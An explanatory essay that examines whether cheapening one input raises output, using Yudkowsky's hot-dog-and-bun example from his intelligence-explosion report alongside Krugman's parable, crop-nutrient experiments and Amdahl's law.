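# Bottleneck arguments: why making one input cheap may not raise output

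## Can savings inside a mind be spent on more thinking?

A bottleneck argument is the claim that improving one part of a system does little for total output when the output also depends on another part that gets steadily harder to expand. A restaurant with faster ovens serves few extra dinners if every table is already full. People make such arguments about farms, computers, whole economies and minds. The question about minds is whether one that finds a way to think with fewer resources can use what it saves to think more.

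Interest in this question comes largely from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, a forecast Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*.

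Good's conclusion requires a premise about how much each machine improves on the last. A machine might design a successor slightly better than itself, which designs one better by a smaller margin, and so on until the improvements are too small to matter. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis: within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quoted Chalmers in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and recast the problem as one of investment. A mind works to improve itself and gets a return in the form of a larger brain, a faster one or a better design. The problem is then whether it can use that return to improve itself further, and how large the next return is. In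 *New report*, the post that announced the work, Yudkowsky asked, "does this process die out or blow up?"

### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky made the question precise by borrowing the neutron multiplication factor, k, from nuclear engineering. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which then releases more neutrons. The factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way. If k is 0.5, one neutron leads on average to half a neutron, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total, counting the first, never passes two. If k is 0.9, the total approaches ten, but the reaction still dies away. The number of neutrons keeps growing as long as k stays above 1.

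The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, meaning that each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next round. Its neutron count doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. For the prompt neutrons alone, which splitting atoms emit at once, k was 0.9946. If the prompt k had been 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the length of each round as well as the size of the return, and Yudkowsky applies both ideas to minds. He uses the pile as an illustration, not as evidence that minds behave the same way.

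With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back only log(w), and reinvesting that return hardly helps. If w is 1,000, using natural logarithms, the first return is about 6.908, the second is 6.915, and later returns are the same as the second to three decimal places. Chess gives this view some support, since exponentially more computing power raises an unchanged program's rating only linearly. But programs also change, and by Yudkowsky's figures Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine IBM built to play Garry Kasparov, while running on roughly a fifth of the computing power.

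A k slightly above 1 corresponds to an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested the proceeds of their discoveries, and on this view AI joins that process without changing its character. Yudkowsky attributes the position to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that he had no confirmation. Growth would be steady but not necessarily slow. Hanson predicted a doubling time of between a month and a year for the economy, compared with about fifteen years at the time of the report.

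Yudkowsky defends the remaining case, the explosion, in which prompt k is well above 1. The people who invented farming, science and computers could not use the gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to expand and speed up its own thinking, and it could do much of this by rewriting its software or renting more machines, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

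Economists have since tied similar outcomes to a quantity that AI companies could in principle measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much faster AI algorithms improve when the existing algorithms are 1% better and outside inputs, such as human researchers and training hardware, are held fixed. If the pace rises by less than 1%, progress "fizzles out"; if it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential; if it rises by more, the growth rate itself keeps climbing. This quantity corresponds only loosely to k, because a pile with a constant k of 1.0006 grows exponentially, whereas growth in the economists' model is exponential only at exactly 1%. They agree with Yudkowsky that Good's "unquestionably" was too quick, writing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the feedback runs into a bottleneck.

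### The freed neurons

The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with fewer neurons, using 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. The species could evolve a smaller brain that thinks as well as the old one, or use the freed neurons for more thinking. Which option helps the species more depends on what the additional neurons would accomplish, and that can't be determined from the size of the saving. An AI that rewrites its own code to run on half the processors faces the same choice.

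Yudkowsky gives two reasons why the smaller brain might win, each in a footnote. Extra thinking may not be worth having, just as a person whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on light when bulbs get cheaper. Or extra thinking may be worth having but hard to produce. His example is a meal that takes one hot dog and one bun. Every bun takes the same effort to make, but each further hot dog takes more than the last, so even if buns took no effort, there might not be a single extra meal. If some part of the brain behaves like the hot dogs, neurons saved elsewhere may add little thinking.

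The footnote is part of Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion, though on its own it looks like an objection to one. It is attached to a sentence in the chapter "Some Defenses of a Model of Hard Takeoff" (a "hard takeoff" is a rapid intelligence explosion), which Yudkowsky described in his announcement as his main arguments. In that sentence, he writes that if extra neurons had strongly diminishing returns, brains should shrink when algorithms improve. He then argues that brains were not in that situation, because they grew in the human lineage. The hot dogs and buns example describes a condition under which this inference would fail, but he does not claim that the condition holds.

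He also argues that a rational agent responds to any bottleneck by looking for ways around it and investing where the return is highest, whereas uranium bricks can't work around a rod that absorbs neutrons. An agent short of hot dogs would put its effort into making hot dogs cheaper. This is a fair reason not to treat today's bottleneck as permanent. The argument is weaker if the scarce part is as hard to improve as it is to expand, and whether any part of a mind is like that is an empirical question.

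### The vocabulary of costs

An *input* is anything a process uses up or occupies, and the *output* is what the process produces. When someone makes jam at home, the inputs include berries, sugar and the cook's time, and the output is pots of jam.

Suppose the cook picks wild blackberries and counts costs in minutes of work. Berries for each of the first four pots take 10 minutes to pick. The nearest bushes are then bare, so the fifth pot's berries take 40. Cooking takes 8 minutes a pot. The five pots take 80 minutes of picking and 40 of cooking, or 120 in all, so the *average cost* is 24 minutes a pot. The *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more unit, was 48 minutes for the fifth pot. A cook deciding whether to make a sixth should look at the marginal cost, because the average includes the nearby berries that were quick to pick.

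A *cost share* is the fraction of total cost that goes on one input, so picking has a share of two thirds. Cost shares can indicate how output responds to more of an input. Cunningham and colleagues derive that, for a producer who minimizes costs and whose output doubles when all inputs double, 1% more of an input raises output by 1% times that input's share. For an input that takes 30% of the budget, that is about 0.3%. This rule is for small changes, so it doesn't justify multiplying by the old share when an input has become a hundred times cheaper.

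*Complements* are inputs that a process needs together, so more of one adds little without more of the other. Extra jars, for example, don't yield more jam without more berries. Most pairs of inputs can partly replace each other, and economists measure how easily with the elasticity of substitution.

An input *scales poorly* if each additional unit takes more effort to get than the last. Wild blackberries scale poorly because the cook has to walk farther for each basket, whereas each extra bag of sugar from the shop is no harder to get. If the cook then gets a device that does the cooking instantly, berries are the limiting input, because the increasing effort of gathering them holds output down.

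*Reinvestment* means using what a system saves or produces to enlarge or improve the same system, as when the cook sells some jam and buys a larger pan. The speed of the returns then matters as well as their size. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Someone who reinvests the second return every hour ends the year with about 6,300 times the original stake. The example assumes that the same opportunity remains available all year, and a bottleneck argument is often a reason to doubt that assumption.

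### Three claims under one name

Suppose the cooking device works and the cook has 40 minutes to spare. Someone who says that berries are the bottleneck could mean that output cannot rise at all. This is true only if the supply of the limiting input is fixed, as it would be if the wood held only enough berries for five pots. A single extra pot would refute the claim.

They could mean instead that output rises by less than the saving suggests. Suppose the berries for a sixth pot take another 40 minutes. The spare time is then enough for one more pot, an increase of a fifth. Judging by the average, we would expect two and a half more, since five pots now take 80 minutes, or 16 each. The whole difference arises because the sixth pot takes longer than the average pot. Yudkowsky's conclusion about brains is this weaker claim, although his example of meals suggests something stronger. He writes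 that a large saving in neurons does not necessarily put a brain in a position to do "significantly more total cognition", which leaves room for somewhat more.

The other possibility is that output rises, perhaps by a lot, but growth then fails to sustain itself. A system with a k of 0.9 ends up with ten times its first gain and then stops growing. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, output also keeps growing when acceleration fizzles out, but at a falling rate. Their rough calibration, which they present with many warnings about the data, suggests that AI research falls into this category. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and say that it has been rising. AI systems can still become much more capable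 because companies keep adding chips and staff, so rapid progress alone does not show that growth is self-sustaining. A period of real acceleration would not prove that the acceleration will last either, because the economists expect "growth spurts" that end when the part of the work that AI speeds up is no longer the part that matters.

Yudkowsky considers a version of this claim that rests on human history. People went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but much of the gap may come from language and writing, which let knowledge accumulate across many people. A species can cross that threshold only once, so if most of the gain came from crossing it, we shouldn't expect better brains to bring another gain as large. He replies that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet inventions have kept coming. He is willing to believe that humans crossed thresholds,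 but he strongly doubts that such a young species has already crossed all the large ones. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from one unrepeatable gain that growth must stop, but it leaves open how hard the next threshold will be to reach, and the value of k depends on that.

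## The hot-dog-and-bun example worked through

In Yudkowsky's example, every meal needs one hot dog and one bun. A bun always takes 1 unit of effort to make. The first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, so three hot dogs take 6 units in all and nine take 45. A household that makes all its own food and has 54 units of effort each day would use 45 on hot dogs and 9 on buns, and eat nine meals.

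The household then gets what Yudkowsky calls "a magical bun factory", which makes buns without any labour. This frees 9 of the household's 54 units of labour, or a sixth of the total. But the tenth hot dog takes 10 units, so the household still eats nine meals.

The household misses its tenth meal by a single unit, which might look like a lucky choice of numbers. It isn't, because the same thing happens at every number of meals. (Yudkowsky works out only the case of nine. The general result and the variations that follow are extra arithmetic on his example, not claims he makes.) If the household eats n meals, free buns save it n units, and the next hot dog costs n + 1. In full:

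- n hot dogs cost n(n + 1)/2 units
- n meals, with buns, cost n(n + 1)/2 + n = n(n + 3)/2 units
- n + 1 hot dogs, without buns, cost (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 3)/2 + 1 units

The last line is always one more than the line above it.

| Meals now | Total cost with buns | Buns' share of the cost | Cost of one more meal's worth of hot dogs, buns free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 33% | 10 |
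| 9 | 54 | 17% | 55 |
| 99 | 5,049 | 2% | 5,050 |

A household that eats one meal a day spends half its effort on buns, but it still wouldn't get a second meal if buns took no effort. At 99 meals a day, nearly all the effort goes into hot dogs. The share of effort spent on buns therefore shrinks as the household produces more meals.

### The average meal and the next one

Free buns cut the cost of nine meals from 54 units to 45, or by 17%. The average cost of a meal falls from 6 units to 5, and at that average, 54 units would buy 10.8 meals. But the marginal cost of a tenth meal falls by only 9%, from 11 units (10 for the hot dog and 1 for the bun) to 10. The household saves 9 units on buns for the meals it was already eating, and has to spend them on a meal that costs twice the new average.

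A different invention could save the same amount and have a better result. If buns still cost 1 unit each but every hot dog becomes 20% cheaper, nine hot dogs cost 36 units instead of 45, which again saves 9. The tenth hot dog now costs 8 units instead of 10, so the tenth meal costs 9 with its bun, and the savings exactly cover it. The ten meals cost 54 units in total, 44 for the hot dogs and 10 for the buns.

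So two inventions that take the same amount off the daily bill differ in what they let the household produce. Free buns take 1 unit off the cost of the next meal, while cheaper hot dogs take off 2. At any scale, if a household eats n meals, cutting the cost of hot dogs by a fraction 2/(n + 1) saves the same n units as free buns and pays for exactly one more meal. At 99 meals the required cut is 2%, so that household would do better with hot dogs that are 2% cheaper than with free buns.

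Likewise, someone who learns that a new algorithm makes a mind a sixth cheaper to run would need to know whether it lowered the cost of the part that was limiting the mind.

### How much of the zero comes from whole meals

The household gains nothing partly because it can't eat a fraction of a meal. If it could make part of a hot dog with a proportional share of the effort, its 9 spare units would make 0.9 of another hot dog, and output would rise 10%, to 9.9 meals. This version is probably better for thinking about brains, since a brain can grow by a few neurons at a time.

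The result also depends on the exact budget. When buns take effort, ten meals take 65 units, so a household with 54 to 64 units eats nine. Once buns take no effort, ten meals take 55 units. Of the eleven whole-number budgets that used to buy nine meals, ten now buy a tenth. The exception is 54, the budget of Yudkowsky's household.

Whatever its budget, a household that eats whole meals gains at most one extra meal from free buns, because it could never afford the hot dogs for two more. One extra meal is a large gain for a household that has two and a negligible one for a household that has a hundred. The example is therefore good support for the claim that output rises by less than the saving suggests. It supports the stronger claim, that output cannot rise, at only one point in each range.

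To see how much the rising cost of hot dogs matters, suppose instead that every hot dog costs 5 units. Nine meals still cost 54 units, and buns are still a sixth of the total. If the household can eat fractions of meals, free buns let it make 54/5 = 10.8 meals, which is 20% more. Still allowing fractions, the increase is only 10% when each hot dog costs more than the last. The rising cost therefore removes half of the 20% gain, and requiring whole meals removes the other half.

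### A rule for other costs

The comparison also works for steeper costs and larger savings. Suppose the total cost of the limiting input is proportional to Q^α, where Q is the output. If α is 1, each unit costs the same as the last. If α is 2, doubling the output quadruples the cost, which is close to the hot dog costs in the example. If α is 10, doubling the output multiplies the cost by 1,024.

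Let s be the cost share of the cheap input before it becomes free. The limiting input takes up the remaining share, 1 − s. Once the cheap input is free, the whole budget can go to the limiting input, so spending on it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The cost of the limiting input is proportional to the αth power of output, so output rises by the αth root of that factor:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(1/α)

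| Share of the cheap input before it becomes free | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1/6 | × 1.20 | × 1.095 | × 1.02 |
| s = 0.9 | × 10 | × 3.16 | × 1.26 |

The top row has the same cost share as Yudkowsky's buns. Output rises by 10% in his example, rather than 9.5%, because the total cost of n hot dogs, n(n + 1)/2, grows slightly more slowly than n².

The bottom row shows that a rising cost is not enough to hold output down. If hot dogs cost the same as in Yudkowsky's example but each bun costs 45 units, nine meals cost 450 units, and buns account for 90% of that. If buns then become free, the household can make 29 meals for the same 450 units, even though hot dogs are no easier to make. For output to double, the input that becomes free must have accounted for half of the total cost if α is 1, three quarters if α is 2, and 99.9% if α is 10.

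A limiting input can also become cheaper per unit as output grows, as often happens in mass production. In that case, α is below 1. If α is one half, eliminating a sixth of the costs would raise output by 44%. People who expect large returns from a small saving may be thinking of a process like this.

When α is 1, the multiplier is 1/(1 − s), which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Software is 2% of GDP, and in slides from Stanford (2026), Chad Jones calculates that having infinite software today would make people just 2% richer. The formula gives 2.04%. The agreement shows that a small cost share can keep the gain small even when no cost is rising. It doesn't show that an economy works like a meal with fixed ingredients, because Jones and Tonetti's model allows limited substitution between tasks.

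Such a figure may understate future gains. Notes from Princeton (2026) on a talk about the same model specify that the 2% assumes infinite productivity in *current* software tasks. If software became so cheap that people used it for work they now do in other ways, more than 2% of the economy would be getting cheaper. The share s describes how people spend their effort before the change, so it leaves out uses they haven't yet found. But the formula also assumes that the cheap input becomes free, and an input that only becomes cheaper will raise output by less.

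We can also apply the rule to the brain from Yudkowsky's main text, which learns to do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. This saves a twentieth of the brain's energy. If the rest of the brain needs the same energy for each extra unit of thinking, spending the saving on more neurons would produce about 5.3% more thinking. With α at 2 it would produce 2.6% more, and with α at 10, 0.5% more. The largest gain is about ten times the smallest, and the example doesn't show which is closest to the truth. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know either, and writes that he thinks he knows "relatively little" about "size" as a kind of cognitive investment.

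### Krugman's hot dogs

The economist Paul Krugman had used the same two foods sixteen years earlier in *The Accidental Theorist* (1997), a column for the online magazine Slate. He was arguing with the journalist William Greider, who had written a book about the dangers of global capitalism. According to Krugman, Greider saw industries producing more with fewer workers and concluded that supply was growing faster than demand across the whole economy. Krugman invented an economy of hot dogs and buns to show why this conclusion doesn't follow.

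His economy has 120 million workers, and people always eat each hot dog with one bun. Each takes two person-days to make, so the economy produces 30 million of each per day, with 60 million workers making hot dogs and 60 million making buns. A new technology then lets a worker make a hot dog in one day. Consumption rises to 40 million hot dogs with buns per day, with 40 million workers making hot dogs and 80 million making buns.

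A hot dog with its bun used to take four person-days and now takes three, so 120 million workers can make 40 million pairs a day. Output rises by a third and employment in hot dogs falls by a third, while total employment stays the same. If productivity in buns doubled too, the economy could produce 60 million of each with 60 million workers in each industry, as Krugman says.

The better hot-dog technology frees a quarter of the workforce, and the economy gets the full benefit because the next meal takes three person-days, the same as the average meal. In Yudkowsky's household, the next meal and the average meal differ, which keeps the household from benefiting fully.

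Suppose buns in Krugman's economy became harder to make as output grew, with the total labour for buns rising as the square of the number produced. If the economy starts from the same 30 million meals and 60 million bun makers, the new hot-dog technology raises output to only about 35.6 million meals, a rise of 19% instead of 33%.

Even if the labor needed for each hot dog or bun doesn't rise with output, there is still a ceiling, because people want the two foods together. If the productivity of hot-dog workers doubled a second time, the economy could make 48 million meals, and after a third doubling about 53 million. It could never make more than 60 million, because every bun takes two person-days and there are only 120 million workers. The single invention in Krugman's example leaves output below that limit. Each further doubling would move more people into making buns and add less output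 than the one before.

Krugman says his story looks like recent American history if hot dogs stand for manufactures and buns for services. Between 1970 and the time he was writing, the output of both roughly doubled. Employment fell slightly in manufacturing and grew by 90% in services. By those figures, the labour needed per unit of services stayed nearly constant as services expanded, falling by only about 5%.

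But the American economy also added more than 45 million jobs over the period, whereas the parable holds the workforce at 120 million. Manufacturing employment fell only slightly, so most of the additional service workers must have come from growth in the workforce. The record is decent evidence that services could grow without needing much more labour per unit of output, but weaker evidence about what an economy does with the labour it saves.

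The Forward's *What Globalization Has Wrought* later said that Greider had turned out to be right. As the article describes it, Greider argued that new technology and the move of factories abroad were eliminating good middle-class jobs, which would leave consumers with less to spend and hold back demand. He and Krugman disagree about whether people will buy the extra meals, which the labour arithmetic can't show. Krugman answers that if the economy produces and sells twice as much, total income doubles too, so there is no reason for consumption to lag. He allows that demand can fall short in a recession, but he considers that a monetary problem that monetary policy can fix.

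A household that is full after nine meals and one that can't afford a tenth will both make nine when buns become free, and the same issue arises for minds. Yudkowsky covers the full household separately, with his example of a person whose rooms are already bright enough. To tell which kind a household is, we could make hot dogs cheaper too and see if it eats more.

### What the example depends on

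Yudkowsky's result rests on four assumptions. Relaxing any of them far enough brings back the tenth meal.

Each meal needs both a hot dog and a bun. A tutorial from the University of Toronto models processes of this kind by taking the smaller of the two input quantities. Here that is min{hot dogs, buns}, so nine hot dogs and a thousand buns make nine meals. At the other extreme are perfect substitutes, which the tutorial represents by adding the inputs together. If a household were equally happy with either food, it would eat only the free buns.

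Most real cases are somewhere in between. If the household were willing to put half a hot dog in each meal and fill up on bread, its nine hot dogs would make eighteen meals. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) discusses a similar case in the building trade, where plasterers can demand higher wages because builders need them. He pointed out that the rise would be smaller if builders could do without plaster or get people from outside the trade to do a tolerable job. The power of one necessary input over the others is, in his words, "tempered by the principle of substitution".

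**The cost of the limiting input climbs.** The example assumes this. If hot dogs cost a flat 5 units each, the household would get its tenth meal and have 4 units left over. The example also assumes that the household can't learn to make hot dogs more cheaply. Once buns are free, making hot dogs just 2% cheaper would bring the cost of ten down to 53.9 units, within the budget of 54. The household might do well to spend a day's spare effort looking for such an improvement.

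This favours Yudkowsky's view that a capable agent will find a way around a bottleneck, but only when the cost rises as slowly as it does here. If α were 10 and the cheap input again made up a sixth of the cost, hot dogs would have to become 58% cheaper to go from nine meals to ten, even if buns were free. How promising the search is therefore depends on how steeply the cost rises as well as on the household's ingenuity.

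**The saving is less than the cost of the next hot dog.** The household saves 9 units and needs 10. If buns had cost 2 units each, nine meals would have cost 63 units, and free buns would have saved 18, enough to buy the tenth hot dog with 8 units left over. Yudkowsky applies his example to an improvement that "significantly" shrinks the total cost of the brain, but the larger the saving, the harder it is to argue that it would lead to little extra thinking. If a better algorithm removed nine tenths of the cost, α would have to be about 10 for the gain to be no more than a quarter.

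The example assumes that the household's effort budget is fixed. But the bun factory cut the extra effort needed for a tenth meal from 11 units to 1. A household that thought a tenth meal was worth 5 units would have refused it before and would gladly work a little longer for it now. So an improvement that yields no extra meals within the old budget can still be a reason to enlarge the budget. If the extra meal gave the household the strength to do more work, the next day's budget would be larger again. Similarly, a species can spend more of its energy on thinking if the thinking brings in enough food, or prevents enough deaths, to justify the extra energy.

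## Limiting factors in crops and computers

In Yudkowsky's example, hot dogs limit output because of the costs he chose. On a real farm or in a real computer, someone has to find out which input is limiting. Agricultural scientists have worked on this problem since the first half of the nineteenth century, and computer engineers since the 1960s. In both fields, an input is limiting if adding a little more of it, with every other input unchanged, raises output. (The partial derivative of output with respect to that input is positive.) An input can be essential without being limiting. Wheat dies without water, but in a wet spring another millimetre of rain may not increase the harvest.

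This definition allows several inputs to be limiting at once, but the law of the minimum adds the claim that only one can be. The German agronomist Carl Sprengel proposed the law, and the chemist Justus von Liebig made it famous. Under it, growth depends on the nutrient that is scarcest relative to what the plant needs, and adding more of any other nutrient has no effect. In 1905 the British botanist Frederick Blackman extended the idea to light and temperature by restating it in terms of the rate of a process, which he wrote is "limited by the pace of the slowest factor". In both versions output is the smallest of several numbers, like the household's min{hot dogs, buns}.

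Suppose a tonne of grain takes 20 kg of nitrogen and 4 kg of phosphorus, and the soil in a field supplies 60 kg and 16 kg. (These are round numbers for illustration.) If the field obeys the law exactly, fertilizer has these effects:

| Fertilizer | Nitrogen is enough for | Phosphorus is enough for | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 3 tonnes |
| 40 kg nitrogen | 5 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
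| 8 kg phosphorus | 3 tonnes | 6 tonnes | 3 tonnes |
| Both | 5 tonnes | 6 tonnes | 5 tonnes |

Nitrogen alone adds one tonne, phosphorus alone adds nothing, and the two together add two tonnes. A pair of nutrients can therefore raise yield by more than the sum of their separate effects, even in a field that follows the law perfectly. To contradict the law, an experiment would have to show that nitrogen and phosphorus each raise growth when added alone.

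### Fertilizer experiments

Some crop trials come close to the simple law of the minimum. In *Economically Optimal Rate for Nutrient Application to Maize*, a study from Ghana, plots without nitrogen yielded 3.68 tonnes per hectare, compared with 4.44 without phosphorus and 4.37 without potassium. Higher doses of phosphorus or potassium made no significant difference, and the paper suggests the law as a possible reason. Nitrogen was probably the limiting nutrient, although the higher doses may have had a small effect that the trial did not detect.

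Limiting factors are less clear-cut in wild vegetation. *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers* (Elser, Bracken and colleagues, 2007) pooled 653 experiments in fresh water, 243 in the sea and 173 on land. In each one, researchers had added nitrogen, phosphorus or both and compared the growth of plants or algae with an untreated control. Nitrogen alone and phosphorus alone had about the same average effect as each other, both in fresh water and on land, contrary to the usual view that phosphorus limits growth in lakes and nitrogen limits it on land. Adding both had a much larger effect than adding either one in all three environments.

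Arizona State University, where Elser worked, used hot dogs and buns to explain limiting nutrients to the public. ASU News' *Professor updates ecosystem model* calls a cookout with buns to spare "hot-dog limited". In most of the places Elser's team looked at, though, the two nutrients seem to run out at nearly the same time. The team attributes the large joint effect to a dose of one nutrient quickly making the other limiting, as in the field above, where phosphorus stops the yield at 4 tonnes.

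Averages over a thousand experiments can't show how often each pattern occurs, so Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011) sorted experiments one by one in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*. They used the 641 experiments that had tested all four combinations (no fertilizer, nitrogen, phosphorus and both).

| Pattern | What raises growth | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single limitation | One nutrient; the other adds nothing | 95 | 15% |
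| Serial limitation | One nutrient alone, and the second once the first is there | 141 | 22% |
| Simultaneous co-limitation | Only the two together | 114 | 18% |
| Independent co-limitation | Each nutrient alone | 65 | 10% |
| No response | Neither, alone or together | 131 | 20% |
| Negative response | Some treatment has a negative effect | 95 | 15% |

In 54% of the experiments, adding both nutrients had a larger effect on growth than the sum of the effects of adding each alone. The first four rows account for a smaller share, probably because the 54% includes cases where one nutrient alone reduced growth. In 59 experiments, such a loss disappeared when the researchers added both nutrients. Too much of one input can therefore do harm, whereas extra buns do a household no harm.

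The law of the minimum predicts single and serial limitation, which together make up 37% of the experiments. It allows simultaneous co-limitation only as an exact tie and rules out independent co-limitation. Harpole and his colleagues conclude that the law fails in at least a quarter of cases. A more cautious count of failures would include only the 10% of experiments in which each nutrient had an effect on its own, since ties don't strictly contradict the law. But ties in 18% of experiments would be a remarkable coincidence unless something tended to balance the supplies.

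These shares also depend on the threshold for a response. Growth had to rise by at least 38.5% to count, so a meadow that gained 30% from nitrogen and 30% from phosphorus could be classed as unresponsive to either. With lower thresholds, many more experiments show independent co-limitation. The combined share of the two kinds of co-limitation ranges from about 25% to 40% as the threshold varies from over 200% down to 5%.

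Streams more clearly violate the rule that only one input limits growth at a time. *Anaemic Streams* tested algae-bearing films in 40 streams, of which about 33 responded to added nutrients. Nitrogen added alone increased growth in 27 streams, iron alone in 17, phosphorus alone in 14 and zinc alone in 9. These 67 responses mean that a responsive stream had, on average, about two nutrients that could each raise growth without the others.

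Pooled results also mix experiments with different doses and methods. The Nutrient Network, a group of researchers, avoids this problem by running the same fertilizer trial on grasslands around the world. Each site treats plots of 5 by 5 metres with every combination of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. *Grassland productivity is limited by multiple nutrients* (Fay, Prober and colleagues, 2015) reports results from 42 sites. *Interactions among nutrients govern the global grassland biomass–precipitation relationship* (Fay, Gherardi and colleagues, 2025) covers 71 sites over 4 to 14 years. *Dominant Species Drive Biomass and Diversity Responses to Nutrient Inputs* (Fay, Risch and colleagues, 2026) examines one Texas prairie in detail.

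| Trial | Nitrogen alone | Phosphorus alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 grasslands | +18% | +9% | +27% | +40% |
| 71 grasslands | +23% | +6% | +29% | +43% |
| Texas prairie | +15% | +6% | +21% | +33% |

In each trial, the two nutrients together produced about one and a half times the sum of their separate effects. This agreement counts for less because all three analyses draw on the same network, and the Texas prairie was also one of the sites in the 2015 paper. These figures are also averages, and the sites differed widely. Of the 71 grasslands, only 15 showed a joint effect larger than the sum. In another 21 the joint effect equaled the sum, 16 responded to one nutrient only, and 15 responded to neither.

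Plants grew more in wetter grasslands, and the increase per millimetre of average annual rainfall was 51% larger on plots with all three fertilizers than on untreated plots. In a dry, nutrient-poor meadow, water and fertilizer therefore each look less valuable than they would if the meadow had more of the other.

The law of the minimum has trouble explaining these experiments partly because Liebig meant it for individual crop plants, while the experiments measured whole communities. A meadow can have several limiting nutrients even if each species in it has only one. On the Texas prairie, nitrogen and phosphorus together increased the growth of broad-leaved herbs by 76%, while either alone increased it by only about 10%. The grasses varied with the amount of light instead. The limiting factor therefore differed between groups of plants, and it could also differ between regions of a brain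 or industries in an economy.

### Plants that adjust their spending

Arnold Bloom, Stuart Chapin and Harold Mooney gave a reason to expect near-ties between limiting inputs in *Resource Limitation in Plants* (1985), which treats a plant as a business. A plant uses sugar to grow roots, which take up nutrients, and leaves, which capture light. If a gram of sugar brings more growth when used for roots than for leaves, the plant grows faster by shifting sugar from leaves to roots. Such shifts help until an extra gram would bring the same growth in either place. Several inputs then limit growth at once, because more of any of them would increase it. The argument applies equally to an animal dividing its energy among its organs.

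A small calculation shows how much this changes the results of an experiment. Suppose each unit of growth takes one unit of nitrogen and one of phosphorus, and neither can replace the other. The plant has 100 units of energy, and it uses 3 to acquire each unit of nitrogen and 2 to acquire each unit of phosphorus. It acquires 20 units of each and grows by 20. A researcher then gives it 5 units of one nutrient or of both, which take no energy to acquire.

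| Gift | Growth if the plant can't change its spending | Growth if it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 5 nitrogen | 20 | 23 |
| 5 phosphorus | 20 | 22 |
| 5 of each | 25 | 25 |

A plant that can't adjust how it uses its energy shows simultaneous co-limitation, meaning that adding nitrogen or phosphorus helps only if the other is added too. A plant that can adjust responds to added nitrogen by spending less energy on acquiring nitrogen and more on acquiring phosphorus. Each nutrient then helps when added alone, and the two effects add up. The nutrients are strict complements in both plants. An experiment that finds each nutrient helpful alone may therefore be detecting a shift in how the plant uses its energy, rather than one nutrient chemically substituting for the other.

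Looking for a single bottleneck makes little sense in a system that has adjusted this way. Every input the plant spends energy on limits growth a little, by an amount that depends on its share of the energy budget. Nitrogen takes 60% of that budget here and phosphorus 40%, so giving the plant 5 units of nitrogen adds 3 units of growth, while giving it 5 units of phosphorus adds 2. Yudkowsky's household has also adjusted, since it makes equal numbers of hot dogs and buns, but hot dogs still take most of the effort.

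Real plants only partly balance their nutrient supplies. If they did so perfectly, single and serial limitation would be rare, but in the data of Harpole and colleagues they are more common than the two forms of co-limitation. Roots take time to grow, and they can't extract phosphorus that isn't in the soil. Harpole's team also checked whether co-limitation was more common where nitrogen and phosphorus in the environment were balanced, and found no relationship. That test was weak because the measurements included nutrients in forms that plants can't use.

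### Amdahl's law

An engineer can usually speed up some parts of a computer job much more than others. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that this limits what many processors can achieve together, because some steps have to happen one after another.

Suppose a job takes time T on one processor. A fraction p of that time goes on work that can run k times faster, for instance by dividing it among k processors. The rest takes as long as before. The new time is (1 − p)T + pT/k, and dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

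speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). This is the meal formula with flat costs, using time in place of effort. If a job takes 100 minutes and 95 of them can be divided among processors, the other 5 remain however many processors there are, so the whole job can become at most 20 times faster.

| Processors | Minutes for the divided part | Total minutes | Speed-up |
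|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 5.095 | 19.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The 5 undivided minutes matter more as processors are added, because the rest of the job takes less time. On one processor, halving them would save 2.5% of the time. On 100 processors, they account for 84% of the time, and halving them would raise the speed-up from 16.8 to 29. Doubling the number of processors to 200 would raise it only to 18.3.

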